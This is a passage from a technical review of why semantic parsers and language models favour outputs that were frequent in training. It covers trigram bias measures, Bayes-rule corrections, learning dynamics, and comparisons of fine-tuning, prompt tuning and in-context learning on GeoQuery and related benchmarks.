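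They also tested the account by building new splits. When they removed a parent-child pair and all similar pairs from training, average accuracy on the affected items was 19.7% on COVR and 8.4% on Overnight, compared with 94.6% and 54.2% on ordinary template splits. When they left about half of the similar pairs in training, accuracy was 92.6% and 38.6%. Trigram counts alone do not easily explain this result, because the pairs still absent from training had a count of zero in both conditions, yet the models got most of the COVR items right once they had seen similar pairs. However, removing items also changes the counts of the competing symbols, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of seeing similar pairs.

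The two accounts often predict the same failures, since a structure that never occurs is also as rare as possible. They differ in the following cases:

| Correct structure in training | Competing structure in training | If unseen structures cause errors | If the output prior causes errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurs a few times | Very frequent | Correct output | Error towards the competitor |
| Absent, but a similar one occurs | Very frequent | Correct output | Error towards the competitor |
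| Absent, with nothing similar | None is frequent | Error of no particular kind | No particular tendency to err |
| Absent, with nothing similar | Very frequent | Error of no particular kind | Error towards the competitor |

The river error belongs in the first row. The pair of `river` and `traverse_2` occurs four times in training, so Bogin and colleagues' rule would not flag it. The rule could still predict the error if another structure in the program were missing from training, such as `traverse_2` with `m0` as its child, but Qiu and colleagues give no count for that structure. Shaw and colleagues reported an error with `major , river`, which never occurs in training. If no similar pair occurs either, that error belongs in the last row, and both accounts would predict it.

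A good test would group items by how often their rarest structure occurs in training. If only unseen structures matter, accuracy should jump between zero occurrences and one, then stay flat. If the output prior matters, accuracy should keep rising with the count and be lower when the competitor is more frequent. Neither group published such a comparison.

There is some evidence that how often a part appears in training matters, as well as whether it appears. Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025), in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, varied the entropy of the distribution of component parts in the training data. Entropy is highest when all parts are equally common and falls as a few come to dominate. Popular model architectures generalised better as entropy rose, which would be surprising if only a part's presence mattered. But an uneven distribution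 could reduce accuracy simply because the model gets little practice with the rare parts, even if it doesn't favour the common ones.

The models' errors are more informative. In one COVR item, the correct symbol was `exists` as a child of `or`, a pair that never occurs in training, and all four models got that token wrong. T5-Base produced `there`, apparently copied from the words "there is dog" in the question. BART-Base produced `ists`, a piece of the correct symbol. The larger models produced `eq` and `with_relation`, which are real program symbols. Since `there` and `ists` are unlikely to be frequent fragments of the training programs, a model's errors on unseen structures don't always follow the output prior.

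Bogin and colleagues examined wrong outputs for which the gold program contained an unseen pair. The first wrong token fell where the model should have completed such a pair in 76.5% of these cases on COVR, 45.1% on ATIS, 31.8% on Schema2QA and 28.4% on Overnight. Outside COVR, most of these errors began elsewhere, so they may have other causes, including the output prior. The two explanations can also both apply to a single error if a missing structure makes the model fail and the prior determines what it writes instead.

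### Comparing models on the same items

The baseline problem affects comparisons between models on the same test items less. In the two-symbol example, r depends on the test set, so it is the same for every model. Dividing one model's ratio of errors by another's cancels r and leaves the ratio of their biases. If one model had a share of 72% and another a share of 50% on the same 100 items, the first would have 2.57 times the bias of the second, whatever the value of r.

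With many pairs of symbols, the cancellation is no longer exact, because each model makes its own set of errors. Suppose the rare symbol is correct in 90 of 100 items in one group and in 50 of 100 in another. Model A confuses the symbols 20% of the time in both groups, so it makes 40 errors, of which 28 (70%) favour the frequent symbol. Model B also errs 20% of the time in the first group but only 4% in the second, so it makes 24 errors, of which 20 (83%) favour the frequent symbol. Neither model is biased, but the less accurate one appears to follow the output prior less.

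Qiu and colleagues observed a similar pattern in some models, which were less accurate with prompt tuning but also agreed less with the trigram model. They suggested that a smaller proportion of the errors from prompt tuning came from overfitting to the output prior. This reading is reasonable, and a different test set cannot explain the pattern. But the same pattern would appear if prompt tuning merely added errors on items where rare and frequent symbols are equally likely to be correct.

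Comparing the models only on items that both get wrong would remove this effect, because the gold outputs would be the same for both. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends comparing models question by question, which here would mean scoring the two wrong programs for each item and averaging the differences. Fine-tuned models, at least, probably share enough errors for this. Bogin and colleagues found that their four fine-tuned models all succeeded or all failed on 75% to 87% of the items, depending on the dataset. However, the comparison would ignore items that only one model gets wrong, where a difference in bias could be largest.

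## Theoretical reasons why a model would follow frequent outputs

Probability theory and research on how neural networks learn both give reasons to expect fine-tuned models to rely to some extent on the output prior, although the errors of fine-tuned parsers don't establish how strong that reliance is. The simplest reason is that a frequent output is often the best guess.

### When the common relation is the better guess

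Bayes' rule shows how the output prior enters the distribution that a parser should learn. The probability that a question x and a program y occur together has two equivalent forms:

p(y | x) · p(x) = p(x | y) · p(y)

Dividing both sides by p(x) gives p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / p(x). When a parser compares programs for a single question, p(x) is the same for all of them, so

p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) · p(y)

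where ∝ means "is proportional to". The factor p(x | y), known as the likelihood, is the probability that someone who wants the program y would phrase the question as x.

In the river error, the parser chooses after `river ,` between `loc_2`, which occurs 51 times in the training programs, and `traverse_2`, which occurs 4 times. The prior odds are 51/4, or 12.75 to 1 in favour of `loc_2` (the trigram model's ratio of 10.4 was lower because of smoothing). Suppose that, in the parser's model, "flows through" is ten times as likely when `traverse_2` is correct as when `loc_2` is. The odds are then 12.75/10, or 1.275 to 1, still in favour of `loc_2`. This gives `loc_2` a probability of 56%, so greedy decoding writes `loc_2`.

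Choosing `loc_2` would be the right decision if the evidence for `traverse_2` were only 10 to 1. Among 100 such questions from the training distribution, `loc_2` would be correct for 56 and `traverse_2` for 44. The parser is right to use the prior, but its estimate of 10 to 1 is far too low for anyone who knows English.

### Correcting for a different output distribution

The same decision can be wrong on a test set with a different output prior, q(y). If people phrase each program in the same way as before, the likelihood p(x | y) is unchanged, and Bayes' rule for the test set is q(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) · q(y). For the training set, the rule implies that p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) / p(y). Substituting this into the test-set formula gives

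q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) · q(y) / p(y)

The correction divides the parser's probabilities by the training prior and multiplies them by the test prior, which some methods do during decoding. If the two relations are equally common in the test set, the river example becomes:

| | `loc_2` | `traverse_2` |
|---|---|---|
| Parser's probability, p(y \| x) | 0.560 | 0.440 |
| Training prior, p(y) | 0.927 | 0.073 |
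| Test prior, q(y) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| p(y \| x) · q(y) / p(y) | 0.302 | 3.022 |
| Corrected probability | 9% | 91% |

With equal priors, only the 10-to-1 evidence matters, so `traverse_2` has a probability of 10/11, or 91%. If the test prior matched the training prior, the correction would make the parser less accurate, because it would write `traverse_2` on questions where that is correct only 44% of the time.

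The assumption that p(x | y) stays the same is most plausible for whole programs, since the wording of a question shouldn't depend on whether it is in the training or test set. But a test program that never occurs in training has a training prior of zero, so the correction would divide by zero. Applying the correction to single tokens avoids this problem but makes the assumption less plausible. The likelihood of a question given `traverse_2` is an average over every possible continuation of the program, weighted by how common each one is. A TMCD split is designed to change which continuations are common, so this average can change even if people phrase every program the same way.

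The formula also assumes that the parser weights the prior correctly. A parser that counted the prior twice would give `loc_2` odds of 12.75²/10, or about 16 to 1, which is a probability of 94%. Dividing by the prior once would lower the probability only to 56%, so the parser would still write the wrong relation.

### Why the bias needs imperfect learning

When the input fully determines the output, only one program has a likelihood above zero for a given question, so no finite prior odds can outweigh the evidence for it. This holds for semantic parsing, except where questions are ambiguous or annotation is inconsistent. The output prior would therefore not affect a perfect parser's predictions, and a parser biased towards frequent outputs must have learned the task imperfectly.

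The rarer a relation is, the stronger the evidence the parser needs to choose it. To give `traverse_2` a probability of 99% when the other relation is 12.75 times as common, the parser needs evidence of about 1,260 to 1 (99 × 12.75), compared with 99 to 1 if the two were equally common. A parser that underestimates all evidence equally will therefore make more mistakes on rare relations than on common ones.

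Klein and Manning (2002), in *Conditional Structure versus Conditional Estimation in NLP Models*, constructed a seven-item dataset on which a model chooses a frequent class over the correct but rare one. Each item has a two-word context and a class. Three items have the context "a b" and three have "b a", all in class 1. The seventh has "a a" and is in class 2. Klein and Manning used a naive Bayes model, which assumes that the words in a context are independent of each other once the class is known. Half the words in class 1 are "a", so the model gives "a a" a probability of 1/4 in class 1, although it never occurs there. In class 2, the model gives it a probability of 1. The model therefore treats "a a" as only 4-to-1 evidence for class 2, although it is conclusive. The prior odds are 6 to 1 for class 1, so the model gives class 1 a probability of 60% and chooses it.

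The model in this example learned the joint probability of classes and words. When Klein and Manning instead maximised the probability of the class given the words, the same model's prior for class 1 fell almost to zero and it got all seven items right. Fine-tuning uses the same kind of objective, because it maximises the probability of the gold program given the question. A model trained this way can give frequent outputs less weight than their share of the training data whenever this fits the training examples better.

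Their experiments with real text support this. On a task that required choosing the right sense of a word, the conditional objective raised test accuracy from 73.6% to 76.2%. For the word "amaze", all 70 test items had the sense that was less frequent in training, and the conditional objective raised accuracy by a relative 28%. This is evidence against the idea that the fine-tuning objective by itself produces a strong output prior. However, the conditional objective helped less when there was little training data, and GeoQuery's training set is also small. Most of the words for which the conditional objective did worse had very small training sets.

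### Explaining away

A parser writes one token at a time, so the output prior can also take effect through the tokens already written. This is related to explaining away in causal reasoning. If either a sprinkler or rain could have made the grass wet, learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely. In a sequence model, the input and the preceding output tokens both help to predict the next token. If the preceding tokens predict it well enough, training does little to make the model use the input.

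Suppose that `state` follows `count (` in every training program that contains `count`, such as `answer ( count ( state ) )`. Both the word "states" in the question and the tokens `count (` then predict `state`. For each token, fine-tuning minimises a loss of −log p, where p is the model's probability for the gold token, and the size of the update towards that token is proportional to 1 − p. Once the tokens `count (` alone have raised the probability of `state` to 0.99, the link between "states" and `state` in this position grows fifty times more slowly than at a probability of 0.5. The model therefore gets almost no training in using the question at this point. If a test question then asks for the number of rivers, the preceding tokens strongly favour `state`. The model may still have learned from programs such as `longest ( river )` that "rivers" goes with `river`, so its prediction depends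 on how well this knowledge carries over.

The river error is harder to explain this way, because both relations follow `river ,` in training. A parser that ignored the question at that point and predicted each relation in proportion to its count would have a loss of 0.08 on each of the 51 common cases and 2.62 on each of the 4 rare ones (using natural logarithms). The average is 0.26, compared with 0.69 if the two relations were equally common, so the parser has less to gain from using the question. But the push on each rare case is 0.93, which is close to the maximum, so these cases still have a strong effect on training. To explain the error, we also have to add that a large model can reduce the loss on four examples by memorising them, without learning what "flows through" means in general.

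Training on gold prefixes, known as teacher forcing, makes the preceding tokens more useful because in training they are always consistent with the question. If the prefix contains `river`, the model doesn't need to check the question again to find that it is about rivers. During decoding, the model generates the prefix itself and may make an error. It was not trained to resolve a conflict between the prefix and the question, so it may continue with tokens that usually follow the mistaken prefix. This can make an error spread, but it cannot explain the first wrong token, such as `loc_2` in the river error, where every earlier token was correct.

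Yu, Blunsom and colleagues (2016), in *The Neural Noisy Channel*, proposed a way to prevent explaining away. They trained one network to estimate p(x | y), the probability of the input given the output, and another to estimate p(y), then applied Bayes' rule by searching for the output with the highest product. A translation that omits part of the sentence gets a low p(x | y), because the omitted words are hard to predict from it. For the river question, the network would have to predict the words "flows through" from each candidate program, so it could not skip them. The method does not weaken the output prior, however, so p(y) would still favour `loc_2`.

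Their results are consistent with explaining away but don't prove it. In translation from Chinese to English, the method scored 26.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, while a direct model of p(y | x) with a similar design scored 23.3. The direct model sometimes left out content, such as the word for "investigation" in one sentence. The estimate of p(y) came from 4.3 million additional English sentences, but these alone can't account for the gain, since adding the same estimate to the direct model didn't change its score. On German word inflection, the method did worse than the direct model, scoring 78.1% against 87.7% for nouns. All these networks were small and had no pretraining.

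Explaining away can also work in the opposite direction. Klein and Manning found that in a tagger that predicted each word's part of speech from the word and the previous tag, the words outweighed the previous tags, the reverse of what earlier researchers had suggested. In the sentence "All the indexes dove", the word "the" can only be a determiner, so its tag gets a probability of 1 whatever the tag of "All". The tagger therefore made no use of the fact that two determiners rarely occur in a row, and gave "All" its most common tag, which was wrong here. When Klein and Manning hid the words that have only one possible tag, accuracy rose from 89.2% to 90.4%.

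They attributed this to words predicting tags much more precisely than previous tags do. Programs are different because brackets, commas and argument structure make many tokens easy to predict from the prefix. In `answer ( intersection ( river , loc_2 ( m0 ) ) )`, the model may need the question only to predict `intersection`, `river` and `loc_2`. But a model that learns to ignore the question when writing brackets could still use it for those three tokens, so a predictable format doesn't necessarily make it choose the wrong relation.

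### What neural networks learn first

Whether the model relies on the prefix instead of the question may also depend on which it learns to use first. Kang and colleagues found that networks often fall back on the best guess they can make without using the input. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) showed that networks can also start from this guess, matching the average output before they learn to distinguish between inputs.

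They proved this for deep linear networks, a simplified type of network whose training they could describe with exact equations. Such a network learns several patterns that link inputs to outputs, each at its own speed. According to their equations, a pattern reaches half its final strength at time

t = (τ / 2s) · ln(s / (d · a₀) − 1)

Here s measures how strongly the pattern links inputs and outputs across the training set, d measures how prominent it is in the inputs, a₀ is its initial strength and τ depends on the learning rate. For small initial weights the logarithm varies little, so a pattern with twice the s takes roughly half as long to learn. Under a symmetry condition on the data, the pattern that gives every input the same average output has the largest s. Intuitively, every training example helps the network learn the average output, but only examples that contain "flows through"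 help it learn what the phrase maps to.

Rubruck and colleagues found the same early phase in image networks. It disappeared when they placed each class in a separate region of a larger image, so that inputs from different classes had nothing in common. Questions about geography share many words, so a similar phase is plausible for a parser. But the image networks went on to learn the correct outputs. An early preference for common outputs would explain errors at the end of training only if the model never fully learned the rare cases.

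Machine translation is closer to semantic parsing, since the model also learns from pairs of inputs and output sequences. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2021), in *Language Modeling, Lexical Translation, Reordering*, found that translation models first learn to model the target language and only then improve as translators. *Unveiling the Role of Pretraining in Direct Speech Translation* (2024) reports that, over these phases, the source sentence's contribution to the predictions falls substantially, rises as the model learns to translate, and then levels off while the translations become more natural. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) found that models trained on more data rely more on the source. If this holds for parsers, a training set of 440 programs would favour reliance on the prefix.

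### N-gram statistics during pretraining

The most extensive evidence that language models learn n-gram statistics early comes from pretraining. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined 1,418 versions of models saved at different points in training, with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. Most were Transformers from the Pythia and GPT-2 families, and the others used the Mamba and RWKV designs. The models were trained on either The Pile or OpenWebText, two large collections of English text.

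Michaelov and colleagues compared each model's probabilities for words in new sentences with n-gram probabilities from text collections, for n from 1 to 5. Early in training, the models' predictions correlated most strongly with the frequency of single words. The correlation with word pairs peaked next, followed by the correlations with longer sequences in order of length. As the correlations with longer sequences rose, those with shorter ones fell, and fell further in larger models.

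They then tried to predict each model's log-probabilities from word frequency, 5-gram probability and the word's similarity in meaning to the preceding words. When the effect of word frequency peaked, these measures explained 86% to 98% of the variance, depending on the model. The share fell afterwards but stayed at 50% or more, even for the largest models.

Even a perfect language model's probabilities would correlate with word frequency, because frequent words really are more likely to occur, so a high share of explained variance does not by itself indicate bias. The more relevant finding is that word frequency still had an effect after accounting for 5-gram probability. Michaelov and colleagues concluded that the models give frequent words too much probability relative to their 5-gram probability. Another possible explanation is that the 5-gram estimates are imprecise, because many five-word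 sequences never occur even in a large corpus and the estimate then falls back on shorter ones. Word frequency could therefore contain useful information that the 5-gram estimate lacks.

### Combining cues that conflict

The order of learning doesn't determine what a trained model does when two cues point to different tokens. Bau and Andreas (2021), in *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?*, studied this using sentence openings that end in an unexpected word. They compared a local prediction, based only on the last word, with a global prediction, based only on the words before it. The networks' actual predictions were closest to a weighted product of the two:

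log p ≈ λ₁ · log p_global + λ₂ · log p_local + constant

The weights varied by language. Predictions were closer to the local model in English and to the global model in Finnish and Chinese. For English, weights of roughly one half each gave the best fit.

A parser that combined the question and the prefix in this way could favour common relations more than Bayes' rule justifies. Suppose that "flows through" is 20-to-1 evidence for `traverse_2`, and the prior odds are 12.75 to 1 against it. Combining these correctly gives `traverse_2` a probability of 61%. Now suppose the parser makes one prediction from the question alone and another from the prefix alone, and gives each a weight of one half. The prior keeps its full weight because both predictions include it, but the evidence from the wording appears in only one, so it shrinks from 20 to √20, or about 4.5 to 1. The odds for `loc_2` become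 12.75/4.5, and the parser writes it with a probability of 74%. The prediction from the question alone favours the correct answer, so the bias comes entirely from how the parser combines the two predictions.

Bau and Andreas also proved that log-linear models, a simpler type of model, behave approximately like this under certain conditions. The main condition is that either cue alone predicts the next word almost as well as both together. In such data the cues rarely disagree, so training provides little information about which cue to follow when they do. The proof does not cover deep networks, and its error bound is often too loose to be informative.

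### Whether the findings apply to fine-tuning

Michaelov and colleagues studied only pretraining, and Bau and Andreas trained small language models from scratch on ordinary text and artificial languages. Neither study had separate inputs and outputs, so applying their results to a model that turns questions into programs is an extrapolation. The translation studies had both, but they concern models learning to translate, not a pretrained model learning a new output language from a few hundred examples.

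Because of pretraining, T5 already represents English well before it sees any GeoQuery items, which might help it use the question from the start of fine-tuning. But it still has to learn the n-gram statistics of the programs, and these may be easier to learn than the meaning of each relation. *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (Du, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2021) found that fine-tuned classifiers pick up shortcuts very early in training, but those shortcuts were words in the input. Researchers could test for this directly in a parser by saving it at regular intervals during fine-tuning and measuring each time how closely its predictions follow the trigram counts and how much they change when the question changes.

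## Comparisons across model sizes, fine-tuning and prompting

If a parser favours frequent outputs because it has enough spare parameters to memorise a few hundred programs, larger models should do this more, and models adapted by training fewer parameters should do it less. Qiu and colleagues varied both model size and adaptation method, so their results partly test both predictions.

### Models, sizes and methods

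The researchers used five T5 models, with 60 million to 11 billion parameters, and three PaLM models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion. They fine-tuned all the T5 models and the two smaller PaLM models. They applied prompt tuning only to T5, because it had rarely been tried on models of PaLM's type, which process input and output with the same component. They used in-context learning only with PaLM, because T5's pretraining consists of filling gaps in a text, which is poor preparation for reading a list of examples and adding the next answer. A version of T5 with extra training on continuing text still did much worse than PaLM in their preliminary tests.

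No model therefore received both prompt tuning and in-context learning. T5 allows a comparison between fine-tuning and prompt tuning, and the two smaller PaLM models allow one between fine-tuning and in-context learning. On TMCD1, the split with the river error, the accuracies were as follows (in percent):

| Model | Fine-tuning | Prompt tuning | In-context learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small (60M) | 66.1 | 57.9 | |
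| T5-Base (220M) | 65.8 | 59.7 | |
| T5-Large | 68.8 | 66.4 | |
| T5-3B | 67.0 | 67.3 | |
| T5-11B | 62.4 | 83.3 | |
| PaLM-8B | 76.4 | | 39.1 |
| PaLM-62B | 71.8 | | 51.2 |
| PaLM-540B | | | 60.9 |

The last column is for prompts whose examples the retriever chose from the question alone, without access to the gold output.

The accuracy of fine-tuned T5 hardly depended on model size. The drop from 66.1% to 62.4% is about one standard error for the difference between two samples of 330 items. Over the three TMCD splits, T5-Small averaged 68.3% and T5-11B 67.6%, and over the three template splits both averaged 82.5%. The main exception was CFQ, a large dataset of generated questions with SPARQL queries. On one of its compositional splits, accuracy rose from 13.4% to 29.8% as model size increased.

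Prompt tuning scored lower than fine-tuning at the smallest model size, but at 11 billion parameters it scored higher on all seven compositional splits of GeoQuery. On the TMCD splits, this advantage appeared only at the largest size. At 3 billion parameters, prompt tuning averaged 62.3% over the three splits, compared with 67.0% for fine-tuning. On TMCD3, prompt-tuned T5-3B scored 54.5%, less than T5-Small, while T5-11B scored 86.7%. The result for the TMCD splits is therefore based on one model size and three training runs. On the template splits, prompt tuning was already ahead at 3 billion parameters, with 85.1% against 80.4%.

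In-context learning improved with each increase in model size, but PaLM-540B still scored lower on TMCD1 than a fine-tuned T5-Small with one nine-thousandth as many parameters. On the length split, however, PaLM-540B reached 57.9% with in-context learning, while the best fine-tuned model reached only 44.2%.

### Trigram bias and accuracy

Qiu and colleagues published the results of their trigram comparison only as curves. Larger fine-tuned models were not reliably less biased towards frequent fragments. The trend with size was more favourable with prompt tuning, and with in-context learning the bias also fell as PaLM grew.

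These trends may partly reflect accuracy. Only errors contribute to the gap between the average trigram scores of predictions and gold outputs, so

average gap = error rate × average gap per error

Even if the average gap per error stayed constant, the overall gap would change in proportion to the error rate. With the TMCD1 accuracies above, it would grow by 11% from T5-Small to T5-11B with fine-tuning, shrink by 60% between the same models with prompt tuning, and shrink by 36% from PaLM-8B to PaLM-540B with in-context learning. Qiu and colleagues describe the same pattern, which could therefore arise without any change in the kind of errors the models make. The trends are good evidence that larger prompt-tuned models make fewer errors that favour frequent fragments, but not that their remaining errors are less biased.

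Accuracy cannot explain why some models did worse with prompt tuning and yet agreed less with the trigram model. Qiu and colleagues don't name these models in their discussion, but T5-Base on TMCD1 can illustrate the point. It made 18% more errors with prompt tuning than with fine-tuning, so if the gap per error stayed the same, the overall gap would also be 18% larger. If the overall gap were smaller than with fine-tuning, the average error would have to favour frequent fragments less. Extra errors that favoured neither frequent nor rare fragments could not explain a smaller overall gap, because they would lower the average per error but leave the overall gap unchanged.

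Either the prompt-tuned models replaced rare fragments with frequent ones less often, or they made some errors with even lower trigram scores than the gold outputs. Malformed programs could have such scores, since they may contain token sequences that never occur in training. Small prompt-tuned models do have trouble with output languages. On CFQ's random split, prompt-tuned T5-Small got no queries right, while the fine-tuned version got 99.4%. Qiu and colleagues used unbalanced brackets as a rough measure of malformed programs and found that such brackets generally became rarer as models grew. A low trigram score is therefore a good sign only if the program is well formed.

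### Copied programs and ignored domains

Two other counts measure a model's failure to recombine what it has learned, and neither needs a trigram model. On GeoQuery's compositional splits, Qiu and colleagues counted predictions that exactly matched a whole program from the training set. Larger fine-tuned models produced more of these copies. Fine-tuned models' accuracy changed little with size, so a general increase in errors cannot explain much of this trend.

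Larger models did better than smaller ones on some questions and worse on others. On the question about cities named m0, T5-Large made the same mistake as T5-11B, while fine-tuned T5-Small wrote the correct program. On the question about the length of the longest river, T5-Small and T5-Base left out `len`, while the three larger models included it. Qiu and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate changes in both directions, so they don't show which direction is more common.

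The other count uses SMCalFlow-CS, a dataset of requests to a digital assistant. Some requests create calendar events and others concern an organisation's structure, such as who someone's manager is. The cross-domain test items require both, such as a request for a meeting with one's manager. In the hardest setting, only 8 of the 20,965 training examples combine the two domains, so the output prior favours single-domain programs by about 2,600 to 1.

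Qiu and colleagues found that larger fine-tuned models tended to produce single-domain programs more often, reducing the information from the other domain to a piece of text. For the request "Make me an event for 3 pm tomorrow with my team", the gold program looks up the team with `FindTeamOf` and invites its members. After fine-tuning, T5-Small and T5-Base did this, but T5-3B and T5-11B created an event titled "my team" and invited nobody.

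The output prior predicts this error, but the model still used part of the request. It copied "my team" into a familiar calendar program instead of translating the phrase. The error could also arise if the larger models had learned too little from the eight examples that combine the domains. With 32 such examples, size made almost no difference for T5, which scored 58.6% at the smallest size and 59.2% at the largest. With eight, T5-Small scored 15.8% and T5-11B 11.4%, though T5-Base did better than both.

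Qiu and colleagues did not observe a similar rise in copied or single-domain programs with model size for prompt tuning and in-context learning, but prompt tuning still made many errors. With 8 cross-domain examples, it scored 0.0% on the cross-domain test at every size. With 16 examples, T5-11B reached 10.0% and the smaller models stayed at zero. With 32, T5-11B reached 23.6%, compared with 59.2% with fine-tuning. The prompt-tuned T5-11B scored about 83% on single-domain requests, almost the same as with fine-tuning, so it had learned the calendar and organisation domains separately.

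### Why the adaptation method could matter

Prompt tuning trains very few parameters. If each of the 100 trained vectors contained 1,024 numbers, there would be about one trained parameter for every 100,000 in T5-11B. This makes it hard to memorise whole training programs, which could explain why larger models did not copy them more often. But an output prior takes little space to store. A tendency to write `loc_2` after `river ,` is much simpler than a rule for when "flows through" requires `traverse_2`, so a method with few trainable parameters might capture only the tendency.

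The results on SMCalFlow-CS fit this objection. Training minimises the average loss, and the 8 cross-domain examples out of 20,965 contribute very little to it. Fine-tuning can store a few exceptions in parameters that hardly affect other requests. In prompt tuning, all requests share the same 100 vectors, so a change that helps with the exceptions may make the common cases worse. In GeoQuery, `river , traverse_2` occurs in 4 of 440 programs, about 24 times as often as the cross-domain examples occur in SMCalFlow-CS. So prompt tuning may help with combinations that are uncommon but not with ones that are almost absent.

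Prompt tuning may also help because it leaves the model's knowledge of English intact. A large pretrained model presumably represents the distinction between "flows through" and "located in". Fine-tuning on a few hundred programs could weaken that distinction if most training examples don't require it, whereas prompt tuning only has to connect the distinction to the right symbols. This would explain why prompt tuning improves with size, since larger models have more knowledge to preserve. Qiu and colleagues did not test this directly.

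In-context learning may reduce the bias for a different reason, because the distribution of outputs in the prompt can differ from that in the training set. Suppose the words "flows through" lead the retriever to select all four training programs with `river , traverse_2` but only 12 of the 51 with `river , loc_2`. The ratio of `loc_2` to `traverse_2` is then 3 to 1 in the prompt, compared with 12.75 to 1 in the training set. These numbers are invented, but prompts for TMCD1 held 44 examples on average, a tenth of the training set, so the selection can change the proportions considerably.

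Qiu and colleagues also tested a retriever that chose examples by their similarity to the gold output. It is impractical because it needs the answer in advance, but it makes the right fragments more common in the prompt. It raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 60.9% to 67.0% on TMCD1, and from 4.7% to 33.9% on the cross-domain test with 8 examples, but lowered it from 81.6% to 68.0% on one template split. The gains may come from a needed symbol appearing in the prompt at all, rather than from it appearing more often.

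Ordinary retrieval often fails to supply the symbols the program needs. For "Schedule a meeting with my manager", the most similar training example might be "Schedule a meeting with Alex", which contains nothing about managers. "Who is my manager" would be more useful, although it shares fewer words with the request. On the cross-domain development items, the question and the examples chosen by shared words together contained every token of the gold program only 57.7% of the time, and PaLM-540B got just 16.3% right. On GeoQuery's TMCD splits, the figures were 96.4% and 68.7%.

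### Limits of the size comparison

Qiu and colleagues did only one run per split, so they could not separate the effect of model size from chance differences between runs. Some irregular results suggest that these differences are large. Fine-tuned PaLM-8B scored 76.4% on TMCD1 and 81.2% on TMCD3, but 51.2% on TMCD2, where PaLM-62B scored 66.4%.

Qiu and colleagues also chose the training settings on smaller models to save computation. They selected the learning rate for fine-tuning on T5-Base and PaLM-8B, and for prompt tuning on T5-3B. Fine-tuned T5-11B ran with settings chosen for a model one fiftieth of its size, and prompt-tuned T5-11B with settings chosen for a model about a quarter of its size. If the best learning rate depends on size, the comparison at 11 billion parameters favours prompt tuning. They acknowledge that tuning the settings separately could improve the results.

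### Later comparisons with newer models

Newer models still struggle with compositional tasks, whether fine-tuned or prompted. *CompoST* compared the two approaches in over 400 experiments on questions with SPARQL queries. Fine-tuning generally outperformed in-context learning on the standard version of the task, but few-shot prompting did better on the easy questions of another version. The fine-tuned models' macro F1, an average score that combines precision and recall, fell from 0.45 on easy questions to 0.29 on medium and 0.09 on hard ones.

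Prompting alone also had little success in *Learning to Substitute Components for Compositional Generalization* (2025). LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B could hardly solve COGS-QL, a compositional task, with ordinary worked examples, even when these included intermediate reasoning. The models did better with a method that supplied examples suited to the task's components, and improved as it supplied more of them. *Reinforcing Compositional Retrieval* selects examples step by step, and its tests include TMCD1, which has only 440 training items. Using more of these to train the retriever leaves fewer to put in the prompt, which makes retrieval worse.

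None of these results shows whether newer models follow the output prior less, because low accuracy may have other causes. Fu and Liu did use a trigram measure on newer models, but they compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, not models of different sizes.

### The pretraining prior in prompted models

A model that is prompted without fine-tuning does not learn an output prior from a fine-tuning set, but it still has the prior from pretraining. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this prior affects tasks where the probability of the output should be irrelevant. One task was to decode a sentence written in rot-13, a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places in the alphabet. The encoded letters completely determine the answer, however unlikely the decoded sentence is in English.

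McCoy and colleagues prepared sentences of high, medium and low probability, using GPT-2 to estimate the probabilities. For the cipher, they checked that the encoded sentences were similarly probable in all three groups, so that only the answers differed. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the high-probability sentences correctly and only 13% of the low-probability ones. They found the same tendency in other tasks:

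| Task for GPT-4 | Accuracy, probable answer | Accuracy, improbable answer | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% | 1.8 |
| Restoring the word order of a reversed sentence | 97% | 53% | 15.7 |
| Translating Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% | 4.2 |
| Swapping each article with the word before it | 83% | 2% | 5.8 |
| Forming a word from first letters | 76% | 67% | 1.4 |

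The ratios in the last column, calculated from the accuracies, compare the error rate when the correct answer is improbable with the error rate when it is probable. They therefore resemble the ratio a/b that would measure a parser's bias, and they avoid the baseline problem of Qiu and colleagues' 72%. However, these error rates include every kind of mistake, not just replacements of improbable answers with probable ones. The result for article swapping is also less clear than the others because the probabilities of the input and the output were closely linked.

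In another experiment, McCoy and colleagues took probable sentences and changed one word in each to a similar but implausible one, such as "others" to "otters". When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 decoded the altered sentences from rot-13, they produced the plausible word more often than the correct one. GPT-4, for example, wrote "others" instead of "otters". The pretraining prior is the best explanation, because random mistakes with letters would rarely produce exactly the word that fits the sentence. However, the correct word was always the less plausible one, so errors could hardly have favoured implausible words.

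McCoy and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked GPT-4 to count the items in a list. It was more accurate when the answer was a common number. In one example, it counted 30 letters correctly but also answered 30 for a list of 29. To check that the difference wasn't just due to common numbers being smaller, they compared common numbers with their immediate neighbours. Accuracy was much higher for the common ones.

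The models also produced familiar text when they could not do the task. GPT-4's accuracy on shift ciphers was above 75% for shifts of 1 and 3 places, which often appear on the internet, but 2% for a shift of 2. When McCoy and colleagues asked it to decode text shifted by 10 places, its answers included the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. They explain that the prior has more influence when a model has not learned the task. Fine-tuned parsers may rely on the output prior in the same way, although GPT-4's prior comes from pretraining.

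In 2024, McCoy, Yao and colleagues extended the study to Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, and again found that probability affected accuracy. They claim only that improbable answers are harder for language models to produce, not impossible. Most of their experiments used simple prompts, and they note that prompting a model to reason in steps can raise accuracy substantially.

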